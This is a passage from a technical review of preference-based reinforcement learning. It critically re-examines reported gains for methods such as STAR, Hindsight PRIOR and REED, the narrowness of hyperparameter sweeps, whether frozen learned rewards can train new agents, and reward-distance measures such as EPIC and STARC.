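| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
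| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 34.8% above MRN's, the paper's headline gain. SURF scored below PEBBLE, the reverse of what Park and colleagues found. The paper lists settings for PEBBLE and STAR but not for SURF, so it is unclear whether SURF kept its task-specific thresholds. The window task also had only 100 queries here, compared with 400 in the original study, which makes early errors more likely.

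The paper also claims a 29.7% gain in offline tests with human labels, but the scores don't support a gain of that size over the strongest competitor. On the eight maze, hopping and walking datasets, STAR averaged 75.1, about 4% higher than the best competing method, DTR, at 72.3. On four robot-arm datasets, STAR scored 77.0, lower than another method, IPL, at 79.3. The evidence may also be weaker than it first seemed, because the preprint describes the same STAR scores as averages over 15 runs, not 15 episodes as in the published paper.

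The researchers measured overestimation on Cheetah by comparing the agent's value estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, with the discounted true return its policy then earned. SURF overestimated by 32%, MRN by 25% and STAR by 7%. STAR's lower figure fits the purpose of its policy term, but the value estimates come from the learned reward, and the preference labels do not determine that reward's overall level. With a discount of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises every long-run value by 10. Softened answers also shrink the gaps between learned rewards, which could change the value estimates even if the agent were no more cautious. A fairer test would compare each estimate with the return the policy earns under the same learned reward.

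### Flat sweeps and narrow ranges

If performance barely changes with an extra term's weight, the method may be robust to that weight, or the sweep may have covered too small a range to reveal an effect. The preprint's sweep of the policy weight η on Cheetah shows how easily the conclusion can depend on the range tested.

| Policy weight η | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 542.1 | 579.7 | 697.3 | 710.7 | 713.5 |

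The return rises by 20% as η increases from 0.1 to 1, but by only 2% from 1 to 10. Testing only values from 1 to 10 would therefore make η seem unimportant. The sweep ends before the return begins to fall, so it doesn't show how large η can safely be.

In STAR's ablation, the agent trained "without" the policy term probably still had a weak version of it. The published paper gives that agent's return as 579.7, which is the preprint's figure for η = 0.1. The published return for the full method, 713.5, is the preprint's figure for η = 10, although the preprint used η = 6 and the published paper lists 0.1. If the term was still active in the ablation, its full contribution on Cheetah is about 171 points, not 134.

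Several recent sweeps are narrow. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines a learned human reward with the environment's own, tests only weights of 0.1 and 0.2 for the learned reward. Yang and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 on two tasks for a term that keeps the numbers describing a state from duplicating one another. They tried a much wider range of weights for the preference term on four Walker tasks and found stable results, although they chose 100 because it consistently did best.

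Scores can also stay flat when the weights vary widely. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the agent's reward is α times its similarity to preferred behaviour minus β times its similarity to rejected behaviour. The paper tests four combinations on one hopping dataset, including cases where α or β is 0, and the scores all lie between 83.9 and 84.7. Either half of the formula is evidently enough on that dataset. The scores would differ more if each half carried information that the other lacked. But with eight runs and standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, the test could have missed a difference of about 3 points.

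Other sweeps found a clear best value. *POLO* (2025) trains a language model to improve molecules and adds a preference loss to reinforcement learning. Performance on new molecules was best when the preference loss had a weight of 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.7 was too high. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model for robots to compare trajectories and to predict progress on a task. Weighting the two losses equally worked better than favouring either one. That sweep measured the quality of the reward model, not of an agent trained on it.

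The best weight can also depend on the task or on another setting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed each of two extra loss terms from their method for repairing reward functions. Removing them made no difference in some environments, but one term mattered more for controlling a pandemic and the other for managing blood glucose. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) steers existing robot policies rather than learning a reward, but it directly tests how the weight interacts with step size. A weight of 1 was best with a step size of 8, but success fell to 55.6% with a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest.

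Chance differences between runs can hide a real effect or look like one. *Residual Reward Models* uses ten runs per setting and averages only the middle half of the scores, because outlying runs are common in this field. SURF's sweeps use five runs per setting, so they are stronger evidence against a collapse in scores than against a modest drop.

Measuring success alone can also make an unsafe weight look safe. In the experiments on steering robots, success recovered at very large weights because the robot had stopped following the requested preference and gone back to its original behaviour.

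## Hindsight PRIOR: weighting an estimate of which moments mattered

SURF and STAR change how confident the reward model becomes, but neither adds information about which steps of a segment led to the teacher's preference. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) introduces Hindsight PRIOR, a method also built on PEBBLE that estimates how important each step was. An auxiliary loss then trains the reward model to give the important steps a larger share of the segment's return.

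### Turning attention weights into reward targets

The estimate comes from a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next state from the states and actions so far. It learns from the agent's stored behaviour, so it needs no labels. The network is a Transformer, which uses attention weights to set how much each earlier state or action contributes to a prediction. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps with the most weight best summarise the segment, and that people comparing clips judge them by the same steps.

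Whenever the system updates the reward model, it processes each labelled segment as follows:

1. The world model reads the whole segment and predicts the state that comes next.
2. For each step, the system adds the attention weights on the state and the action, then averages over the network's $L$ layers. The result, $\alpha_t$, is the step's importance, and over the segment these values sum to 1.
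3. The system adds up the rewards that the reward model currently predicts, which gives the predicted return $\hat G$.
4. Each step gets the target $\alpha_t \hat G$, its share of that return.
5. The auxiliary loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted rewards and their targets.

In symbols, for a segment of $H$ steps,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attn}^l_{s_t}+\text{attn}^l_{a_t}\right), \qquad \hat G = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r_t$$

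$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\hat G\right)^2$$

and the reward model minimises the preference loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{prior}}$.

Suppose the reward model gives each step of a four-step segment a reward of 0.4, so the predicted return is 1.6.

| Step | Importance | Predicted reward | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
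| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.314 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.058 |

The auxiliary loss is the average of the last column, 0.109. The targets also sum to 1.6, so moving every reward to its target would cut the auxiliary loss to zero without changing the preference loss. The auxiliary loss can therefore favor one reward function over another that fits the label equally well. If the predicted return were −1.6, the targets would be negative and step 3 would be assigned most of the negative return.

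Verma and Metcalf set λ to 1,000 on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks and to 5 on the DeepMind Control tasks, which include Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. They describe λ as a constant that puts the preference loss and the auxiliary loss on the same scale. If it does, the auxiliary loss before weighting must have been far smaller on Meta-World, perhaps because the attention weights were more even there or the predicted rewards were smaller. In the four-step example, the preference loss is 0.18 if the teacher prefers the segment to one with a predicted return of 0. The auxiliary term adds 0.54 with λ = 5 and 109 with λ = 1,000.

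### Results with a perfect teacher

The main experiments cover six Meta-World tasks and three DeepMind Control tasks, with five runs each and a perfect simulated teacher. The scores below are success rates or returns relative to SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end. RUNE, another extension of PEBBLE, encourages the agent to explore where the reward models disagree.

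| Benchmark | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Hindsight PRIOR scored much higher than PEBBLE on sweeping an object into a hole (0.69 against 0.51) and opening a window (0.55 against 0.40), but only slightly higher on pressing a button (0.69 against 0.65). The two methods were level on Quadruped. According to the paper's text, Hindsight PRIOR matches or exceeds the other methods on every task, but in the paper's table SURF scores higher on Walker (0.66 against 0.60).

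Verma and Metcalf report that the gains over PEBBLE are statistically significant, with p = 0.006 on Meta-World and 0.008 on DeepMind Control. Those p-values correspond to eight pairs of scores for Meta-World and nine for DeepMind Control, but the paper lists only six and three tasks. Repeating the test on the listed scores gives about 0.014 for Meta-World and 0.22 for DeepMind Control, so the evidence from DeepMind Control's walking and running robots is weak.

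The paper also claims that Hindsight PRIOR reaches 80% success on Meta-World with as little as half the feedback. Every method had the same query budget on each task, so this claim comes from the learning curves, where an agent that succeeds earlier in training has used fewer labels by then. In the door-opening task, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 without it. But succeeding sooner saves labels only while the teacher is still answering queries. The smallest Meta-World budget, 400 queries in sessions of 10 every 5,000 steps, runs out after about 200,000 steps, and any advantage after that saves training time but no labels. Training the agent on half the budget from the start would test the claim more directly.

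### Longer segments and wrong labels

Hindsight PRIOR's performance stayed about the same when Verma and Metcalf lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 200. They take this as evidence that the world model can still find the important steps in a longer segment. However, PEBBLE followed a similar trend, and it has no mechanism to help with credit assignment. If the number of queries stayed the same, longer segments gave both methods more labelled behaviour, which may have made up for the harder credit assignment.

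In the test of wrong labels, the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer to 10%, 20% or 40% of the queries. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% errors it beat PEBBLE with no errors. This test used only the window task, where Hindsight PRIOR already had one of its largest advantages with perfect labels. With that lead, it could lose more performance than PEBBLE to wrong labels and still score higher, so its higher scores don't necessarily mean that wrong labels harm it less.

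The auxiliary loss may still give some protection against wrong labels. It does not use the teacher's answer, so a wrong label cannot corrupt it directly. It also penalises large rewards that depart from the attention weights, which makes it harder for the reward model to fit a wrong label confidently. Any loss that restrains the rewards might have this second effect, whether or not its weights identify the right steps.

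### Why a very large weight fails

Verma and Metcalf also made λ very large, without giving the value, and the agent learned nothing. They conclude that concentrating reward on important states is not enough to train a policy. But the agent may have failed for a simpler reason. If the reward model gives every step a reward of zero, the predicted return is zero, and so are every target and the auxiliary loss. The preference loss is then 0.69 per query, the same as for guessing, but a large enough λ makes that loss negligible.

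The auxiliary loss also does not distinguish a reward for succeeding at the task from a reward for failing at it. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every target and leaves the loss unchanged, so only the teacher's answers can determine which sign is correct.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the auxiliary loss on every segment. Other rewards can also satisfy it, but usually not on every segment, because the reward model gives a state and action the same reward wherever they occur, while their importance depends on the rest of the segment. For example, if a step has an importance of 0.6 in one segment and 0.1 in another, its reward matches both targets only if the second segment's return is six times the first's.

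The four-step example shows how strong the pull towards zero can be. Suppose the reward model has to give all four steps the same reward, and the only data is the teacher's preference for this segment over one worth 0. With λ = 5, the total loss is lowest at a reward of 0.19 per step, which gives the teacher's answer a probability of 68%. With λ = 1,000, the loss is lowest at 0.0015 per step, and the probability is 50.1%. A real reward model can do better by following the attention weights, but only as far as those weights are consistent across segments.

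This experiment would have failed even if the attention weights had matched human judgement perfectly, so it is not evidence of their quality. It is also the paper's only test of λ apart from the standard settings and PEBBLE, which serves as the case λ = 0. One setting per benchmark works and some much larger value does not, but Verma and Metcalf report no values in between, so it is unclear whether λ must be right to within a factor of two or a factor of a hundred.

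### Which part of the method helps

To test whether the attention weights matter, Verma and Metcalf replaced them with equal weights, so that every step's target was the segment's average reward. The auxiliary loss then became the variance of the rewards within a segment. This version did about as well as PEBBLE or marginally better, but clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so evening out the rewards does not explain Hindsight PRIOR's gain over PEBBLE.

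A second variant rescaled the attention weights to try to make them more uneven, and performed about the same as the original. The rescaling always makes the largest weight about 2.7 times the smallest, so it makes the weights more uneven if their original ratio was smaller than that and more even if it was larger. In the four-step example, it would reduce the largest weight from 0.60 to 0.46. The method evidently doesn't depend on the exact size of the weights.

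Neither variant tests whether the weights fall on the right steps. Shuffling the weights within each segment would test this, because they would stay just as uneven but fall on the wrong steps. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) shows why this kind of control is useful. It used records of where people looked to train models that answer questions about images. When the researchers shuffled those records between examples, the models' match with human gaze almost disappeared, but accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 55.9% for the correct records.

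Verma and Metcalf justify the method by arguing that people pay selective attention, but the simulated teacher in their experiments adds up the true reward with equal weight on every step. The gains they report therefore cannot come from matching a person's attention. The attention weights may happen to be high where the true reward is high, or they may make the learned reward easier to optimise for some other reason.

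Comparing the learned reward with the true reward step by step would help separate these explanations. *PRIMT* (2025), a later method with a different auxiliary loss for credit assignment, makes this comparison. Its learned rewards followed task progress more closely than those of a competing method. Verma and Metcalf instead judge the learned reward by the agent's performance.

Hindsight PRIOR combined with SURF performed better than SURF alone, but no better than Hindsight PRIOR alone. Both methods may correct the same weaknesses in a reward model trained on few labels. They may also interfere with each other, since SURF's random cropping favours an even spread of reward and Hindsight PRIOR's attention weights favour an uneven one.

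### Teaching the reward model how the world behaves

Another possible explanation is that the world model adds knowledge of the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change states. Verma and Metcalf tested this with a bisimulation loss, which trains the reward network to represent two states as similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states. The loss improved on PEBBLE only marginally, so they conclude that knowledge of dynamics explains only part of the gain.

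That conclusion depends on how well the bisimulation loss conveys the dynamics, and another method did much better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) presents REED, which splits the reward model into two parts. The first part turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and the second calculates the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. REED trains the first part to predict the next state on all of the agent's experience, then fits the whole model to the teacher's answers.

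The researchers tried two losses for the prediction task. The similarity loss favors a predicted next-state vector that points in the same direction as the real one. The contrastive loss requires the prediction to pick out the real next state from a set of candidates. The table gives returns or success rates relative to SAC, averaged over training and over ten runs.

| Task (queries) | PEBBLE | REED, similarity loss | REED, contrastive loss |
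|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (50) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker (500) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped (50) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped (500) | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah (50) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah (500) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press (2,500) | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into (2,500) | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |

With 50 labels, REED roughly tripled PEBBLE's score on Walker. The paper claims that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, this is true on Quadruped with the similarity loss, but REED falls somewhat short on Walker and Cheetah.

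An auxiliary task based on altered images, which does not teach dynamics, barely helped on Walker with 50 labels, scoring 5.6% against PEBBLE's 5.5%. Knowledge of dynamics can evidently improve results a great deal without attention weights, so REED would have been a harder comparison for Hindsight PRIOR than the bisimulation loss was. Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly because the query budgets differ. *Meta-World+* (2025) also reports that published Meta-World results often use different versions of the benchmark's reward functions, so they can't be compared with each other.

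The collapses in the table have the same kind of cause as the failure of a very large λ. The network can minimize the similarity loss by representing every state with the same numbers, because each prediction then points in the right direction. This is more likely on the robot-arm tasks because their states are already very similar. The contrastive loss prevents this solution, since the network can't pick out the real next state if all the representations are identical, but it allows another shortcut. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the first version of the REED paper, notes that the goal's position differs between episodes on Meta-World. The network can use that position to identify the right candidate while learning little about the dynamics.

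REED has no λ because it alternates between the two kinds of training instead of adding their losses. The balance still matters, but other settings control it, such as the learning rates and numbers of training passes, which varied by task. On the sweeping task, REED trained on the dynamics only at every fifth update of the reward model, because more frequent training made the reward model's predictions of preferences less accurate.

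REED's tests with wrong labels also show that a higher score does not always mean greater robustness. On Quadruped with 2,000 queries, 10% wrong labels cut PEBBLE's score from 0.94 to 0.55 and contrastive REED's from 1.3 to 0.7. REED still scored higher but lost a slightly larger share of its performance. On Walker with 500 queries, REED lost 10% of its performance and PEBBLE lost 18%.

### Whether attention weights show what people notice

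When the labels come from people, the case for Hindsight PRIOR depends on the assumption that steps important to the world model are also important to people. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge this as a limitation and note that people may differ from one another. Their evidence for the assumption is a set of examples, including one from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the world model put weight on the moment when the character launches a jump towards a rope.

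The attention weights come from predicting the state after the segment ends, so they could easily favour different moments from those that decided a person's preference. In the robot tasks, the last state and action are enough to determine that state, so a good world model could put nearly all its weight on the final steps even if the deciding event came earlier. Verma and Metcalf observed weight on earlier steps too, but they did not compare their weights with a simple rule such as favouring the end of the segment.

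*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a baseline that assumes people look at the centre of an image predicts their gaze well. A match between a model's attention and human gaze is therefore impressive only if it is better than this baseline's.

Recent measurements suggest that models' attention only partly matches human gaze, and that training can bring the two closer. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot-control model's ten most heavily weighted image patches overlapped with human gaze by 19% on average, rising to 51% after training on gaze data. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports a rise from 42% to 68% for a model that interprets first-person video. Both results concern which parts of an image matter, not which moments of a clip decide a preference.

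Averaging attention weights can also hide differences between parts of a network. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared language models with people completing sequences of symbols. One group of heads correlated positively with human gaze (0.37 on average) and another negatively (−0.29). Removing heads showed that a model can give weight to part of a sequence without using it for its answer. Hindsight PRIOR averages over layers, so its importance scores may mix weights that resemble human attention with weights that do not.

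Human gaze carries information about preferences. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people over 1,800 comparisons of AI-generated images. Gaze predicted the chosen image with 68% accuracy, and people shifted their gaze towards it about a second before deciding. One way to test the world model's choice of steps would be to record people's gaze as they compare robot clips.

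Researchers can also learn the importance weights from the preferences themselves. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) predicts the teacher's answer from a weighted sum of rewards, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, where each weight depends on the whole segment and each reward on everything up to that step. In tests with real human labels and eight runs per task, replacing a standard reward model with this one raised the average score from 20 to 49 on maze tasks and from 62 to 84 on hopping and walking robots, but only from 73 to 75 on robot-arm tasks.

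These gains may not come from the importance weights alone, because the method also lets rewards depend on earlier events. A different network with that ability but no importance weights scored 24, 71 and 69 on the same groups of tasks. Once the reward model is trained, the agent receives $\hat r_t$ without the weight. The weights therefore help account for the labels but, unlike those in Hindsight PRIOR, do not directly set the size of the agent's reward.

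Capturing human judgements may require rewards that depend on earlier events. In the user study in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), people often judged whether an agent was respectful by the order of its actions, such as whether it picked up garbage before collecting an apple. Hindsight PRIOR's reward model takes only the current state and action as input, so it cannot represent such a judgement unless the state records what happened earlier, however well the attention weights identify the important steps.

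## Whether a learned reward can train a new agent

Most of the ablations described so far score the agent that trained while the system was still learning the reward. That is a fair test for someone who wants only the agent. But someone who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps to train a different robot or switch to a better learning algorithm, needs to know whether it can train a new agent from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues found early evidence that it may not in their 2018 Atari study, where new agents exploited the frozen reward models in three of nine games.

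### Training a second agent on the frozen reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made retraining a new agent their main test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the original agent the sampler because it supplies the clips that the teacher compares. After the last comparison, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a new agent, the relearner, from random starting parameters. They score both agents by the true reward.

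Their main experiment used the running robot HalfCheetah and a method close to PEBBLE, without its exploration phase. For each reward model, a stochastic simulated teacher made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained in total, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

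Samplers that trained for longer got higher returns, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards got lower returns. An ablation that measured only the samplers' returns would therefore have favoured the setting with the least reusable reward. The paper plots average returns but gives no failure rate.

The likely cause is the mix of clips. A sampler with 8 million steps trains for about 160,000 steps between rounds of 40 comparisons, so it may already run well after a few rounds. A sampler with 1 million steps trains for only about 20,000 between rounds. In two example datasets, clips from the longer run cluster at high true rewards, while those from the shorter run cover the range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model fitted mostly to skilled behaviour gives poor guidance to an agent that still moves at random. They did not test this by changing only the clips,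 for instance by adding clips of unskilled behaviour to the longer run.

The sampler avoids this problem because its reward changed as it learned. An early version of the reward, fitted to clips of clumsy movement, trained it to move better. The final version may score clumsy movement wrongly, but by then the sampler no longer moves that way. The relearner starts out moving clumsily and has only the final version to learn from.

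The final reward can also be wrong about places the sampler rarely visited. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid with two halves joined by a narrow gap, and rewarded the agent for staying in the inside half. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the teacher saw little of the outside half, and the reward model sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. The researchers then computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward, and a near-optimal policy will find such a cell wherever it is. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no true reward.

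Averaging five reward models solved this. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers scored about the same as before. The models make similar predictions where they have data, and their errors elsewhere partly cancel when averaged. Suppose the errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 4, and the best real reward is 10. The largest error is typically about 11 with one model, enough to make the agent seek a false reward over the real one, and about 5 with the average of five.

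An ensemble can therefore be useful even if it does not help the first agent. Ibarz and colleagues dropped theirs after finding no benefit from using it to choose queries, but that test could not have shown whether it would help a new agent. However, the evidence that ensembles help new agents comes from one small grid, and McKinney and colleagues did not try them on HalfCheetah. In another small grid, training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners.

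A new agent trained on a learned reward can perform poorly even when that reward favours good behaviour, because the learning algorithm may fail to find the behaviour. Tien and colleagues found this on HalfCheetah with a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons. The new agent earned a true reward of 1,237, far below the 3,447 of an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward also scored the better agent higher, by 816 to 191, so the algorithm was at fault. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse agent higher. McKinney and colleagues do not report how their learned rewards score an agent trained on the true reward, so some of their HalfCheetah rewards may have favoured good behaviour but been hard to learn from.

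Retraining can also succeed. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, new agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons steered a point through a maze almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, with returns of −5.6 versus −5.2. The learned reward still worked after the researchers moved the wall. Two rewards learned from demonstrations failed to train new agents even in the original maze. The new agents earned −27 and −31, while the agents trained alongside those rewards had earned −5.4 and −5.1.

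Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, also trained new agents after changing the environment, for example by strengthening gravity and wind in a lunar landing game. Their method learns one reward from four types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. On the grid tasks, rewards learned from all four transferred better to the changed environments than rewards learned from a single type. In the unchanged landing game, comparisons alone gave 48% of the achievable improvement over random play, and all four types gave 94%, but with more feedback in total. When the researchers fixed the total amount, combinations still did at least as well as the best single type on the continuous tasks, but on the grids one informative type often beat a mixture.

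### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

In the robot-arm experiments by Tien and colleagues, which used no sampler, agents trained with accurate reward models performed badly. More data did not reliably help. Each cell gives label accuracy on unseen pairs, then the new agent's success rate.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% |
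| Feeding | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% |
| Scratching | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% |

The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers compared every trajectory with every other. Its 52,326 comparisons came from 324 trajectories, while a dataset of 780 comparisons came from 40, so it has 67 times as many comparisons but only about eight times as many trajectories. All the trajectories came from a trained policy mixed with random actions, which is unlikely to produce the strange behaviour that a flawed reward encourages.

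In the reaching task, much of the trouble came from distractors, which are inputs that the true reward does not use. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the data, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. The agent could spin its arm far faster than in any example, which made the bonus large. Removing the distractors improved performance drastically, and the agent did worse the more of them remained. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the learned reward depended in the wrong way on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input that the model needed.

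In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which a simulated robot arm handled one of two cubes and the teacher always preferred the larger. They deliberately kept the larger cube the same colour within each task, then swapped the colours. After the swap, the accuracy of a reward model trained on camera images of the pulling task fell from 100% to 5%, and that of one for the picking task fell from 83% to 17%. Guessing would give 50%, so these models had learned to reward a colour.

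More comparisons of the same kind cannot fix this, because colour and size predict the same preference every time. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task brought ordinary reward models only marginal gains. More varied comparisons helped. Training one model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy after the swap to 59% for pulling and 53% for picking.

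Their own method adds a reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction. The reward model is then trained to predict the preference from how the two segments differ along that direction, with a penalty for using any other difference. With images and four tasks, accuracy after the swap was at least 96% on every task. In a separate test without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the answers led to 78% accuracy on the picking task, compared with 54% for an ordinary model. Agents trained on the finished rewards with the colours swapped also succeeded more often. However, a program wrote the reasons and they were always correct, which people's reasons may not be.

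### Wrong answers and missing information

Wrong answers made the problem worse in Tien and colleagues' experiments, but no easier to detect. Their stochastic teacher mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. The reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs was at least as high as with perfect answers, yet the agents did far worse. Adding comparisons seemed to make them worse still, although the share of wrong answers stayed the same. The harm was greatest when the reward model could also use distractors to fit answers it could not otherwise fit.

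A reward model may also need information that the agent can do without. In the feeding task, an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even when the researchers hid the food from it, since moving the spoon carefully to the mouth was enough. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when they included it. The agent that succeeded 4% of the time got the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Designers choosing a reward model's inputs should therefore consider what the teacher looks at, as well as what the agent needs to act.

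A reward model may fail to learn the intended reward even when its inputs contain all the necessary information. In a scratching task, a successful scratch requires contact at a new spot with limited force. The model's inputs included every measurement needed to detect this, but it did not learn to do so even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

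### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training new agents is slow, and it tests a reward in only one environment. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent will go to A, and the reward will look perfect. If an obstacle then blocks A, the agent will go to C instead of B. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare rewards directly.

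One approach is to check how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes as

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and needs no ground-truth reward, so it can be used with real people. Without ties, it equals twice the label accuracy minus 1, so the reaching reward with 97% accuracy would score about 0.94 despite its 10% success rate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns of the same weakness in language models, where accuracy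 on a fixed benchmark can be misleading if the outputs in training differ from those in the benchmark.

The EPIC distance compares rewards on single steps instead. Its first stage removes potential shaping, which would otherwise make equivalent rewards look different. It replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

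where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping has raised the reward for every step out of $s$ by 5, the first term rises by 5 and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ falls by 5, so the result does not change. The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and no correlation gives 0.71.

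The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which steps are used to compare them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes a reward designed to fool the measure. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the maze wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Agents trained on it performed very badly, with a return of −30. Yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured over an expert's behaviour and 0.017 over random behaviour, because neither often reaches that spot. Both distances were smaller than those for the reward learned from comparisons, which did train agents successfully. Only a mixture of expert and random behaviour gave the misleading reward a large distance, 0.40.

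A learned reward can be close to the true reward on its training data but far from it on the states an agent visits when training on that reward. When Tien and colleagues compared a large and a small reward network, the large network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data, at a distance of 0.21 against 0.23. On the states that agents visited when training on each reward, the distance was 0.71 for the large network and 0.60 for the small one. A distance of 0.71 means the large network's reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward on those states.

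A learned reward that is closer to the true reward does not guarantee a better agent. Baur and colleagues measured reward distance and agent performance for eleven combinations of feedback on a grid where reward is rare. Agents trained on the closest reward, at a distance of 0.38, scored 82 on a scale where 100 is about optimal, while those trained on the most distant, at 0.52, scored 94. Each combination had ten runs, so some of this reversal may be due to chance.

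Two later measures take account of which steps the environment allows. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) does so to avoid judging a learned reward far outside its training data. *STARC* adds the guarantee about lost return that EPIC lacks. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for the 2022 measure and 0.86 for *STARC*. Details of the calculation can matter more than the choice of measure. Changing how EPIC scales and compares the adjusted rewards cut its correlation from 0.78 to 0.05. Sampling error can also distort the distances. On a simulated reaching arm, *STARC* gave a shaped copy of the true reward an estimated distance of 0.9, when the correct value is zero, although the estimates still ranked five rewards in a sensible order.

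All of these distances require the true reward, so they are useful mainly for benchmarks. A team working with human labels could still measure how far apart several learned rewards are over the states a new agent visits. Large distances would mean that at least some of the rewards are wrong there, though rewards that are close together could still all be wrong.

### When the model of the teacher is slightly wrong

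If people judge by regret, the usual formula for fitting their answers is wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small error of this kind can distort the reward. They study demonstrations, where the system infers a reward from what a person does, but comparisons raise the same problem.

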